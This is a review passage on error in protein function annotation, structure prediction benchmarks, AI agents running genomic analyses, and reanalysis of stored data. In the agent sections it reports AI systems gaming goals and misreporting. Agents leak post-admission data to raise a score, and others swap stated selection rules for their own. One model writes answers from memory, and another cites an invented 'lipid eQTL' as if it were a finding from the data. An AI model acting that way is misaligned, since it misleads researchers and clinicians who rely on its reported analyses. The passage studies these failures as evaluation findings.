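Some tools also have no way to indicate that none of their labels fits a protein. CLEAN gives an EC number to any protein, even one that is not an enzyme, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*.

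### How a wrong label spreads

Suppose a laboratory misidentifies the activity of protein A. A curator records the result as A's label, and software copies the label to protein B, which resembles A. Later it copies the label from B to protein C, which resembles B but has little in common with A. If someone corrects A's label, the labels on B and C stay wrong unless the database recorded where they came from.

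In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) traced a case like this in EC 1.1.3.15, a class of enzymes that use oxygen to oxidise certain acids. In 2017, BRENDA, the main enzyme database, listed 1,058 different sequences under this code, but only 17 had experimental support. All the confirmed members share a protein domain (a section that folds as a unit) that 78% of the listed sequences lacked.

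The team chose 122 sequences from across the class and produced the proteins in bacteria. It could test only 65, because the rest did not dissolve properly. Of the 24 with the usual domain, 14 had the expected activity. None of the 41 without it behaved like a typical member of the class. An inactive protein may have folded badly, so the estimate that at least 78% of the class is mislabelled relies on the missing domain as well as the assays.

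Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that the error began when earlier researchers described two other enzymes as oxidases, which pass electrons to oxygen. Both are dehydrogenases, which pass electrons to other molecules. By 2019 the class had grown to 1,659 sequences, and the estimated share of wrong labels had risen to 87%. All of the growth came from sequences without the usual domain, since the number with it had fallen by 11.

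A newer tool seems to avoid this error, though that is easier than finding the correct label. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports that the tool withheld the expected code from 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 ones.

One enzyme class can't give an error rate for the whole database. Across all of BRENDA, Rembeza and Engqvist found that about 18% of sequences were less than 25% identical to any characterised enzyme with the same code. The labels on these sequences are suspect, but some may be right, because unrelated proteins can evolve the same activity and the databases miss some published experiments.

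*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) checked 37 well-understood enzyme families against the sequence patterns and key amino acids that each activity requires. In databases that labeled most proteins automatically, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63%, depending on the group of related families. In Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of UniProt, error rates were close to zero for most families. About 85% of the errors in the largest database were labels more specific than the evidence supported, such as assigning a protein to one family when it belonged to a sister family.

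Errors were also becoming more common. Hardly any of the sequences submitted for these families in 1993 were mislabeled, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. When Schnoes and colleagues later looked up 111 of the wrong labels again, only three had been corrected.

Manual review works, but it covers very few sequences. *Functional profiling of the sequence stockpile* reports that curators had reviewed 6,974 of the 94.5 million sequences UniProt gained in three years.

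*Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much review would change protein labels. Curators of BioCyc, a collection of genome databases, had worked through the literature on ten bacteria. On average, they meaningfully changed the labels of 13% of each genome's proteins, with a range from 5% to 23%. This figure differs from an error rate because it includes proteins that had no function listed before and leaves out wrong labels on proteins that nobody has studied, which curators can't correct from the literature.

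Caspi and colleagues also describe an enzyme that nearly every database listed as releasing ammonia, when it actually releases urea. The error had spread to many research projects. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* describes what appears to be the same error, which dates from the 1990s and persisted for more than 20 years.

### The DeepECtransformer audit

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues audited the results of DeepECtransformer, an enzyme predictor that Kim and colleagues trained on sequences from UniProt. Its network is a modified protein language model. If the network makes no prediction, the program copies the EC number of a similar enzyme in Swiss-Prot.

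Their test results looked excellent. They randomly split 22.5 million enzyme sequences into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. F1 was 0.96 with all predictions pooled and 0.81 when they averaged the scores for individual EC numbers. The average was lower because the model did worse on EC numbers with fewer examples.

A random split is a weak test for proteins. Kim and colleagues removed identical sequences, but a test protein could still differ from a training protein by a single amino acid. *Predicting Functional Diversity Within Enzyme Families* (Sokolova and Haslinger, 2026) recommends that test proteins be less than 40% identical to any training protein. At most about 1% of Kim and colleagues' sequences came from Swiss-Prot, and most of the others had automatic labels, so the F1 of 0.96 largely measures how well the model reproduces the output of older software.

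Kim and colleagues then applied the model to 1,569 *E. coli* proteins whose functions lacked good experimental evidence, and it predicted EC numbers for 464. They chose three at random from those likely to be soluble, one from each of three reaction types, and tested them in the laboratory. All three had the predicted activity.

All three tests succeeded, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about the other 461 predictions. If only 37% of the predictions were right, three chosen at random would all pass about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

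De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues sorted 453 of the predictions into these categories:

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but less precise than the existing label | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and new | 3 | 1% |
| Undecided | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong: the activity belongs to a related protein | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong: other published evidence contradicts it | 77 | 17% |
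| Wrong: an implausible repeat of the same code | 126 | 28% |

In 121 of the 136 cases in the first row, UniProt had exactly the same EC number, and 87% of those codes were already in the release that supplied the training data, so the model had probably been trained on the answers. Outside the first two rows, 290 predictions could have given biologists new information. Of these, 3 were right, 42 are undecided and 245 (84%) were wrong.

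The auditors knew the model's prediction when they judged each protein, so they may have been stricter in doubtful cases than a blind reviewer would have been. The evidence for the verdict on repeats is also weaker than the evidence for the other two verdicts. But even without the 126 repeats, published evidence contradicts 119 predictions, while 3 were correct and new.

### Repeated labels and a missing pathway

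Different proteins can correctly share an EC number. The 29 known histidine kinases in *E. coli*, enzymes that help the cell sense its surroundings, all have the same one. DeepECtransformer gave this number to 12 more proteins. None of the 12 resembles a histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that eight do something else. One of them, FepE, is involved in iron transport. The model gave another EC number, for a sugar transport system, to 15 proteins, 11 of which belong to unrelated families of transporters.

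Such repeats are consistent with de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues' suspicion that the model defaults to common labels. The researchers also estimated how much each amino acid contributed to a prediction. A few amino acids stood out in correct predictions, often in the part of the enzyme where the reaction takes place, but hardly any did in wrong ones. This difference could become a useful warning sign, but the comparison used averages over groups of proteins, so it doesn't show how often the sign would be right for a single protein.

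Other errors are obvious to a biologist who considers the whole organism. The model labelled the protein YjhQ as mycothiol synthase, an enzyme that completes the production of mycothiol. *E. coli* doesn't make mycothiol, and its genome lacks the other enzymes of the pathway. The model labelled each protein separately, so it could not account for the missing enzymes. *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations* proposes measures of whether all the labels in a genome make biological sense together, which might expose such errors.

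The model predicted that the protein YrhB has an activity that *E. coli* already gets from another enzyme, QueD. But researchers had shown in a genetic experiment that bacteria without a working QueD lose this activity completely, although they still have YrhB. If YrhB did the same job, some of the activity should remain.

### YciO in the test tube and in the cell

The hardest case to judge is YciO, one of the three proteins Kim and colleagues tested in the laboratory. They chose the comparison enzymes from other bacteria. The activities below are in units per milligram of protein.

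| Protein | Predicted activity | Measured activity | Comparison enzyme | Model's score | Audit's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YgfF | Glucose 1-dehydrogenase | 306 | 206 | 0.63 | Correct |
| YjdM | Phosphonoacetate hydrolase | 140 | 60 | 0.61 | Undecided |
| YciO | L-threonylcarbamoyladenylate synthase | 0.07 | 0.006 to 0.011 | 0.91 | Wrong |

The activity predicted for YciO is the first step in making a chemical modification that cells need in transfer RNAs, the molecules that deliver amino acids during protein production. In *E. coli*, the enzyme TsaC carries out this step. Kim and colleagues compared YciO with an enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and YciO appeared to be at least six times as active. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO with TsaC from *E. coli*, using published measurements at the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions.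 TsaC made 2.8 micromoles of product per litre per minute and YciO made 0.00014, a 20,000-fold difference.

The second comparison is more relevant, because TsaC is the enzyme that YciO would have to assist or replace in the same cell. Experiments in living bacteria support the same conclusion, since *E. coli* can't survive without TsaC even when it makes extra YciO, as Thomas explains in her account of the audit.

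YciO probably arose when an ancestor of the TsaC gene duplicated and one copy took on a new role. It still has most of the amino acids that TsaC uses for the reaction, which may explain both the trace of activity and the prediction. Rembeza and Engqvist had similarly found that some of their mislabelled enzymes showed slight oxidase activity in a very sensitive test, although these enzymes worked 50 to 100 times faster as dehydrogenases.

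YciO's function is unknown. It has a large positively charged surface that TsaC lacks, which suggests that it binds RNA. In many species, its gene is also next to the gene for an enzyme that processes ribosomal RNA. Neither clue depends on the part of the protein that resembles TsaC.

YjdM's function is undecided for a different reason. The protein showed strong activity in the test tube, but in most bacteria its gene isn't near the genes for breaking down this type of compound, and earlier work suggested that *E. coli* lacks the activity. The model's score didn't help separate the three cases, since it was highest for the protein whose prediction the auditors judged wrong.

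Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the audit. In a 2025 review from the same laboratory, *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence*, Kim, Ji and colleagues present the model's original test scores as evidence of its accuracy. The original paper also contains a success that the audit didn't cover. UniProt listed an algal protein as lactate dehydrogenase, but the model predicted malate dehydrogenase, and a laboratory test confirmed the prediction. DeepECtransformer may therefore be useful for finding suspect labels on proteins with well-studied relatives, even though it failed on nearly all the *E. coli* proteins for which it made new predictions.

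### CAFA and the missing negatives

The audit took specialists a great deal of work on one of the best-studied organisms in biology. CAFA, the recurring challenge for function prediction, uses new experiments instead. Teams submit Gene Ontology terms for a large set of proteins by a deadline, and the organisers later score these predictions on the proteins that have since gained experimental annotations.

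Ramola and colleagues report that the fourth round drew 148 methods from 70 research groups. Predictions had clearly improved since the second round, though several older methods still placed in the top ten in many comparisons.

The fifth round ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026) report in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* that methods from this round beat all those from earlier rounds. They credit protein language models, predicted structures and the growing number of experimental annotations. The added annotations make progress harder to attribute, because an unchanged method could improve just by having more annotated proteins to copy from.

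The scores are still far from perfect. CAFA's main measure is the best F1 a method reaches at any cut-off, and the fifth round gave more weight to informative terms than to vague ones. *GORetriever*, a paper from the winning team, reports that adding a literature-search tool raised the score of one of the team's methods from 0.587 to 0.604. The team's full entry, which combined text, sequence and structure, scored higher.

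Methods that use published papers complicate a blind test. CAFA treats a protein's function as new if a curator recorded it after the deadline, even if a laboratory had already published it and a program could have found it in the paper. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues therefore also scored the methods on a stricter set of annotations that had not been published by the deadline.

Databases seldom record what a protein doesn't do, so a missing annotation may only mean that nobody has looked. Sokolova and Haslinger note that researchers rarely report negative results, so developers often create artificial negative examples by pairing enzymes with substrates at random. Some of those pairs may actually react.

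Suppose a protein has ten functions and a method predicts ten, eight of them correctly. By the closing date, experiments have confirmed five of the real functions, including four that the method predicted.

| | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against everything that is true | 8 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Against what is known at closing | 4 | 4/10 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |

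Measured precision is half its real value, while measured recall happens to be right. Recall can be wrong too, because the functions that laboratories confirm first aren't a random sample. A method that is good at predicting functions in popular research areas will score higher than one that is equally good at predicting neglected functions.

Missing annotations may affect methods' rankings less than their scores. In the fourth round, the rankings stayed stable over the five years in which annotations accumulated. They were less stable, and methods did worse, in a new category for proteins that already had some experimental annotations and later gained more. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues also found in the fifth round that predictors make poor use of what is already known about a protein.

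Later experiments can also give misleading answers. If a curator had recorded the YciO test-tube result as experimental evidence, a CAFA-style test would have counted the wrong prediction as correct.

Friedberg (2025), one of the organisers, reports in *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation* that the sixth round opened in October 2025 with $50,000 in prizes. No official results appear to have been published yet.

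### CASP and measured structures

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has run a blind test of structure prediction every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have solved a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence and keep the structure private. Teams submit their models, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structure, usually months later. Every target that remains in the contest is checked this way.

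The best-known CASP score is GDT_TS. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far each amino acid is from its proper place. The score is an average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four values are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 in the 2020 round. At scores above about 90, a prediction differs from the experimental structure roughly as much as experimental structures of the same protein differ from each other.

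In the 2024 round, CASP16, the assessors considered predicting the overall fold of single protein domains a nearly solved problem. Large complexes of several proteins were harder to predict, and RNA structures without a known relative were much harder. Predictions of how tightly drug-like molecules bind were also weak. The best entries reached a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only about 0.4 with measured binding strengths.

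CASP has fewer disputed answers than CAFA, but its targets aren't a random sample of proteins either, because they include only proteins that researchers wanted to study and could measure. Many proteins have flexible regions that never settle into one shape, so no single structure could be the right answer for them.

### What AlphaFold's confidence scores mean

Outside CASP, most users can judge a prediction only by AlphaFold's own confidence scores. The score for each amino acid, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects confidence only in the distances to nearby atoms. Values above 90 count as very high confidence. Values below 50 often indicate a region with no fixed shape, though they can also mean that the prediction failed.

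Because pLDDT is about local distances, two domains of a protein can both score above 90 while their positions relative to each other are wrong. A separate output, the predicted aligned error, covers relative position by estimating how far off one amino acid would be if the predicted structure and the real one were aligned on another. A user who looks only at the pLDDT colours can easily miss a high predicted error between the domains.

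Even predictions with very high confidence scores can be wrong. In a 2023 *Nature Methods* study, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold models with crystallography data. The typical difference between a model and the deposited structure was about 1.0 ångström, compared with 0.6 for two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. Most of the confident predictions fitted the data well, but some had distorted shapes or misplaced parts. The team recommended treating the models as very useful hypotheses.

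The scores also leave out things that users may assume they cover. A high pLDDT doesn't mean that a protein has only one shape, and many enzymes change shape as they work. The score doesn't show what the protein binds, whether a variant damages it, or what it does in the cell.

### Memorised complexes

AlphaFold 3 and similar models, such as Boltz-1 and Chai-1, predict the structure of a protein with a small molecule bound to it. Drug developers want these predictions for new molecules and new binding sites, so it matters whether the models have learned general rules of binding or mostly reproduce complexes from their training data.

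In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues released a benchmark called Runs N' Poses and used it to test four of these models on 2,600 complexes that became public after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was high for complexes that resembled a training example and fell steadily as the resemblance decreased. The decline was somewhat smaller for molecules that appeared in the training data with many different proteins. The team concluded that the models largely memorise how molecules sit in their binding sites.

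Selecting test structures by date alone would have hidden this, because many newly published complexes are near-copies of old ones, often a familiar protein with a slightly altered drug. Testers also have to sort complexes by their similarity to older ones. Unfamiliar complexes may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization, but a model's average score on recent structures will still overstate its accuracy for a laboratory working on something new.

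Also in 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues changed the sequence of CDK2, a human protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, to destroy its binding site. In one version they replaced the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which is too small to hold it in the same way. In another they used bulky phenylalanine, which should fill the space. The models still mostly placed ATP where it sits in the natural protein, sometimes overlapping with other atoms.

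Nobody measured whether these altered proteins bind ATP, and they are unlike anything in nature, so the test doesn't give an error rate for ordinary use. But if a model had learned the physics of binding, its predictions should have changed much more when the binding site was lost. The models also share a limitation with CLEAN, because they show any protein and small molecule a user supplies as a pair, even if the two never bind.

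### From structure to function

An experimental structure can show that a predicted structure was wrong, but it may not establish the protein's function. Crystallographers have solved the structures of both YciO and TsaC. Their active sites look alike, which is partly why the wrong label seemed plausible.

A structure prediction can still help researchers choose the right experiment. The 2026 paper *Backbone Thioamidation of a Ribosomal Subunit Protein in Pseudomonadota* describes work on YcaO, an *E. coli* enzyme whose target was uncertain. The researchers used AlphaFold 3 to model YcaO with each of 4,403 *E. coli* proteins and got three confident matches. One was uL16, a ribosomal protein that others had already proposed as a candidate. Experiments then showed that YcaO chemically modifies uL16 at one amino acid. When the researchers ran the search in reverse, starting from uL16, they got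 two apparent false matches and missed several proteins that should have appeared, so the predictions alone could not have established YcaO's target.

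## What changes when AI agents run the analysis?

The researchers who searched for YcaO's target ran AlphaFold 3 themselves and then tested its prediction in the laboratory. An AI agent, which is a large language model that can operate a computer, can now do the computing part of such work. Given a request, it chooses programs, writes code to run them, reads the output, decides what to do next and writes up a conclusion. It may also search databases and read papers.

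*BaseCamp* (2026) describes an agent for sequencing data. Its language model picks an established variant caller, sets the options and gives reasons for its choices, but doesn't call variants itself. In one example, it raised the minimum base quality from 10 to 18 because an earlier step had found poor quality near the ends of the reads. It also recorded what each filter removed. Human analysts make the same choices, often without writing them down.

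### A run that finishes with the wrong answer

Suppose a hospital gives an agent a list of mutations from a patient's melanoma and asks whether any has a matching drug. The list uses GRCh37, the version of the human reference genome before GRCh38. The best-known mutation in the cancer gene BRAF, for which approved drugs exist, is at position 140,453,136 of chromosome 7 in GRCh37 and position 140,753,336 in GRCh38.

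The agent downloads a table of treatable mutations, which uses GRCh38, and writes a script that matches the two lists by position. The script looks for position 140,453,136. That position exists in GRCh38 but is outside BRAF, so the table has no entry for it. The script treats a missing entry as "not treatable", so the agent reports that no drug matches. Every step runs as written and no error message appears, but the patient may miss an effective treatment.

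A simple check would catch this by comparing the reference letter that the variant file gives at each position with the letter in GRCh38. All the letters agree if the versions match, but only about a quarter agree by chance if they don't, so a single mutation could pass but a list of 1,000 could not. Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang (2026), in *V2G*, describe an agent pipeline that instead compares the positions in a file with a list of 1.3 million variants that gives both GRCh37 and GRCh38 positions. It reports a confident result only if one version has more than 50 matches and over five times as many as the other.

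Silent failures also occur in ordinary software. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents repaired code and confirmed 170 silent failures. Tests and review by a language model were not enough to detect them. These failures were security flaws, so the rate can't be applied to genomics.

### Judging published evidence

In *CGBENCH*, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) tested whether language models can read a paper and judge what it shows about a variant. They gave eight models the papers and rules that ClinGen's expert panels had used. In one task, the model had to decide whether a paper met a criterion, such as showing in a laboratory experiment that the variant damages the protein. The experts had marked 43% of the criteria as met. GPT-4o, which had the highest F1 at 0.63, answered "met" 66% of the time and rejected only 44% of the criteria that the experts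 had rejected. Each false "met" gives a variant points that the evidence doesn't support, which could move it out of the uncertain class.

Models also gave right answers for the wrong reasons. When GPT-4o chose the same type of evidence as the experts, its explanation matched theirs only 49% of the time, or 70% when the prompt included 30 examples. Another language model compared the explanations, and its results agreed only partly with a manual review (F1 of 0.74).

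Those eight models are now old, and newer systems do much better. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ClinGeX, which gives a language model 105 ready-made procedures for tasks such as searching a database or applying a guideline. On 79 variants, it matched the expert classification 89.9% of the time, compared with 49.4% for the best rival. Averaged over three kinds of task, the scores were 71.7% and 45.7%. The team used cases released after the knowledge cut-off of the rivals' models and checked the logs to confirm that no system had looked up the answers.

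Another test measured whether ClinGeX helps professionals judge cases. In each of three areas, 15 professionals judged cases alone, with the general chatbot DeepSeek, or with ClinGeX, giving 45 assessments per condition.

| Area | Correct alone | Correct with DeepSeek | Correct with ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a variant | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| Rare disease | 13 | 14 | 26 |
| Cancer treatment | 14 | 9 | 29 |

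ClinGeX produced a large gain, but its developers ran the test, and nearly half of the variant assessments were still wrong. The general chatbot gave no clear benefit.

### Carrying out whole analyses

Four benchmarks from 2026 test longer pieces of work. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the raw data and methods of 20 published studies and compares the resulting data files with the originals. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) has 97 tasks, each a series of questions, many of which depend on earlier answers. Both cover biology broadly, with more data on gene activity than on variants. *VariantBench* (Bhowmick, Rahmatpour and colleagues, 2026) focuses on finding and interpreting variants, with 118 tasks. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), written for OpenAI, has 129 problems that use simulated data, so the right answers are known, and leaves the agent to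 work out the method.

| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 48% of data files reproduced | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Shaked and Nagisetty | 0.57 out of 1, or 0.67 with feedback and retries | Claude Opus 5 |
| Bhowmick and colleagues | 42.1% of attempts passed | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Li and Ho | 28.7% passed, or 31.5% in Pro mode | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Scores like these go out of date within months. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that the company's best model scored below 5% when work on the first version of that benchmark began. Flaws in a test can also lower an agent's score. Koch and colleagues treat the published files as correct, so an agent loses marks if the original authors made a mistake. Li and Ho used simulated data partly because real data often allow several defensible analyses, and a test may accept only one.

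Agents were better at running standard pipelines than at noticing when those pipelines didn't suit the data. In the variant benchmark, the average pass rate was 16.5% for tasks on genotype reliability and sample identity. Giving agents about 170 software packages instead of a minimal set made no significant difference for the two models tested, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the failures.

One set of tasks used data from a patient with bone cancer who had received a personalised vaccine. The agents had to find neoantigens, altered protein fragments that a vaccine can teach the immune system to attack. Two leading models produced plausible workflows but missed several targets that the patient's doctors had used. The models had set strict cut-offs for how common a mutation must be in the tumour, and had discarded one mutation because an earlier program had tagged it with a warning.

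Li and Ho found that models often noticed a warning sign in the data but didn't change the analysis to deal with it. One of their problems asks for the risk that a couple will conceive a child with a recessive disease after one partner has tested negative:

risk = chance of being a carrier despite the test × chance that the other partner is a carrier × 1/4

The correct answer for a person of African ancestry is about 0.0396 × 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.00277. An agent will get this wrong if it uses the test's average detection rate, because in these data the test misses one deletion more often in people of African ancestry. It will also get it wrong if it estimates the partner's risk only from people who were tested, since they aren't typical of the whole group. Either mistake still produces a believable probability in the right format.

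Shaked and Nagisetty saw agents replace the stated selection rule with their own, for example by testing only genes from a list they had written themselves. One model, Grok 4.3, often wrote whole answers from memory instead of analysing the data.

### An agent that logs its evidence

Baichoo and colleagues tested whether an agent's answers come from the evidence it logs. Their pipeline starts from genome-wide association studies, which look for variants that are more common in people with a given trait. Such a study usually points to a locus, a stretch of DNA with several genes, and the pipeline tries to identify the gene responsible. It collects evidence on each candidate, records every query and ranks the genes. A language model, GPT-5.2, then reviews the ranking.

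The benchmark has 844 loci, 548 for training and 296 for testing. The team meant to keep each gene–trait pair in only one set, but when they checked, they found that 99 test loci shared a pair with a training locus, leaving 197 that did not. They also found that 154 test loci had the same correct gene as a training locus, and 7 had the same lead variant.

For 114 test loci, the pipeline did not find the correct gene, so the benchmark added it to the candidates. The added genes lacked the usual evidence, which revealed the answers. A simple model given only which fields were empty got all 114 right. The main analysis therefore used 135 loci where the pipeline had found the correct gene and an established method, Open Targets, also made a prediction.

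| Method | Correct gene ranked first |
|---|---|
| Evidence ranking without the language model | 71.1% |
| Language model with the ranking and evidence | 79.3% |
| Language model with only the trait and gene names, shuffled | 86.4% |
| Language model with each gene's evidence moved to another gene | 28.4% |

GPT-5.2 improved the supplied ranking, but did better when given no evidence. It had already learned many of the genes in training, and the supplied ranking mostly made its results worse. Counting the overlap between the 548 and 296 loci couldn't detect this prior learning, because it came from the scientific literature rather than from the 548 loci. Open Targets scored 76.3%, too close to the full pipeline's score to distinguish the two.

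The team also compared the answers with the effects of mutations in mice and with inherited human diseases. If a gene affects cholesterol, for instance, damaging it should disturb metabolism. They sorted traits and effects into 18 broad categories. Genes in the mouse data matched about seven each, so a match means little unless other genes at the same locus match less often. The pipeline's choices matched the trait 20 percentage points more often than a random alternative and 6 points more often than the nearest gene. But where the pipeline's choice differed from the benchmark's answer, it did no better than a random alternative. This evidence supports the answers that were already accepted and gives no sign that the pipeline found genes experts had missed. The mouse and disease records also aren't fully independent evidence, since the language model may have read about them.

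Logging exposed errors in the model's reasoning. At one locus linked to LDL cholesterol, the model correctly chose the gene APOB and cited a "lipid eQTL". But the log shows that the model had received only a yes-or-no flag for an eQTL, with no information about lipids or tissues. It had inferred "lipid" from the name of the trait, though the explanation sounded like a finding from the data.

A complete log doesn't make a run repeatable if the model belongs to an outside company. When the team repeated the June test in October with the same prompts, accuracy was 75.6%, below every June run. They couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model or the drop was due to chance.

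### Leakage introduced by the agent

Agents that build predictive models can create new leaks. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict which hospital patients would die and to maximize the AUC. The data included facts recorded after admission, such as the length of stay, which improve the score but can't be used for predictions at admission.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each used information from after admission in 10 out of 10 runs. When the prompt told them to predict at admission and use nothing later, neither model used it in any of 10 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 31%. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided using later information even without the instruction, but in a less controlled chat test. A simple program that keeps adding whichever input most improves the score also picked inputs from after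 admission, so the problem comes largely from the goal of improving the score.

AUC barely reflects the effect of leakage. On real records from 430,731 admissions, leakage raised AUC by only 0.07 but raised a measure close to average precision by 0.38. Bao and colleagues detect leaks with an ordinary program that traces each input to its source and the time it was recorded. Renaming "length of stay" to "severity index" defeated a filter based on column names, but not this program. However, the program relies on what the agent declares about the source.

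LeakBench concerns clinical models, and no outside experts have validated its rules. Similar leaks are plausible in genomics. For example, an agent training a variant effect predictor on ClinVar could use as an input the number of laboratories that submitted a label, which reflects the variant's history more than the protein.

### Cheap reruns and repeated mistakes

In Koch and colleagues' test, an AI agent took an average of 6.8 hours and cost $43 to redo a study, so a laboratory could rerun 100 old analyses for about $4,300. Few laboratories could spare the staff to do that by hand. But even the best agent failed to reproduce half of the files, so a mismatch will often be the agent's mistake and someone has to investigate it.

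Using one agent everywhere can also spread an error. When 40 analysts write their own scripts and one forgets to check the genome version, one project is wrong, but if they all use an agent that omits the check, every project with an old file is at risk. Changing the model may not help much, because Shaked and Nagisetty found similar kinds of failure in nearly all the models they tested. Some errors are less consistent. In *BIABench* (2026), a test on microscope images, scores varied more between repeated runs of one agent than between different agents. Repeating a run can expose these errors, but not errors that recur in every run.

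A language model can review the work cheaply, but its errors may correlate with the agent's, especially if both are the same model. A reviewer that has also learned APOB's role in cholesterol would probably accept the invented "lipid eQTL". In the microscope test, ratings of how well an agent had worked did not distinguish correct runs from wrong ones. Shaked and Nagisetty used Claude Opus 5 to classify failures, including its own. They checked that its classifications were consistent, but not whether humans agreed with them. The test scores themselves came from fixed answer keys.

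Everyday analyses rarely come with an answer key, and even in *BioAgent Bench* (2026), only four of ten tasks have outputs that can be graded as a simple pass or fail. A laboratory can still use ordinary programs to check the genome version and the source of each input. It can also include a Genome in a Bottle sample among the patients' data, without identifying it to the agent, and count the agent's errors on that sample.

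## How can a laboratory find and correct its old errors?

When a hidden reference sample reveals a fault in a pipeline, the laboratory has to find out how long the fault has been there and which earlier results it affected. Whether it can depends on what it stored when it produced those results.

### What to keep with each result

The raw sequencing reads are the most important data to keep. A laboratory that keeps only the much smaller variant file can add new annotations to the variants in it, but can't recover any that the caller missed. *Genomic Reanalysis of Neurodevelopmental Disorders With and Without Epilepsy* describes this limit in a study that reannotated old variant files. An ordinary variant file also has no line for a position where the caller found no variant, so nobody can tell from the file whether the DNA matched the reference genome there or the sequencer had barely read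 it.

The reads alone don't explain how the laboratory reached its answer. For that it needs several other records:

| Record | What the laboratory can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Version and settings of every program and model | Work out which patients a faulty release affected |
| Release of the reference genome and each database | Tell whether "not in ClinVar" meant in 2019 or in 2024 |
| Scores and other evidence, as well as the final label | Find the labels that a changed threshold affects |
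| Everyone who received or used the result | Send them a correction |

Suppose a laboratory counted a CADD score of 20 as evidence of harm before ClinGen's calibration showed that it is evidence against harm. A single database query will list the labels that relied on CADD if the laboratory stored its scores and the evidence for each label. Someone has to reopen every case if the only record is "likely pathogenic". Saved scores matter even more when the model belongs to an outside company, which may change or withdraw it.

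Some standards cover parts of this record. *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing in hereditary breast and ovarian cancer* (McDevitt, Durkie and colleagues, 2024), from the European Molecular Genetics Quality Network, requires reports to give access to details of the test kit, sequencing chemistry and software pipeline. Reports must also name the guidelines behind the interpretation and describe each variant in standard notation with the version of the gene transcript. For the computing, the standard IEEE 2791-2020 defines a BioCompute Object, a structured file that lists an analysis's steps, software versions, settings, inputs and outputs. RO-Crate, a more general format, packages research data with a machine-readable description. Both formats describe how a result was produced, but the laboratory usually has to use its own patient records to list the people who later relied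 on it.

### Reanalysing stored data

The commonest way to look for old errors is to run stored data through current tools and databases. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which this produced a diagnosis for 10% of previously undiagnosed people, after a median of about two years. Individual projects vary widely:

- Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses*, report on Solve-RD, a consortium of 37 expert centres.
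- Microsoft's *Talos* describes a program of that name, built with Australian and American research centres, which repeats the search automatically.
- Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*, compare reanalyses that doctors at Boston Children's Hospital had requested with a central search of the hospital's data.
- *Diagnostic yield of 1000 trio analyses with exome and genome sequencing* covers children tested together with their parents.

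| Project | Reanalysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laurie and colleagues | 6,004 undiagnosed families | 506 diagnosed (8.4%) |
| Microsoft | 4,735 undiagnosed people | 238 diagnosed (5.0%) |
| Rockowitz and colleagues, at a doctor's request | 440 patients | 76 reports changed (17%) |
| Rockowitz and colleagues, central search | 2,144 patients | 33 with a probable cause (1.5%) |
| *Diagnostic yield of 1000 trio analyses* | 97 cases | Cause found in 32 (33%) |

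Much of the spread comes from which cases are reviewed again. Doctors tend to request a review when a patient has new symptoms or a newly discovered gene seems to fit, so reviewing those cases is more likely to produce a new finding than reviewing a whole archive. The Boston search was also deliberately strict.

These yields aren't error rates. Of the 461 small variants that explained a disease in Solve-RD, 67 were in genes that nobody had firmly linked to a disease when the project began, so the first laboratory could hardly have reported them. Another 117 had since gained a new or changed ClinVar entry. ClinVar already listed 70 as pathogenic, but the first team had thought them a poor fit for the patient. The remaining 207 were not in ClinVar, and the project's own experts classified them. For Talos, 45% of the diagnoses came from better filtering and analysis, including analysis of variant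 types that the first test had not examined, and these earlier misses are closer to what most people would call mistakes.

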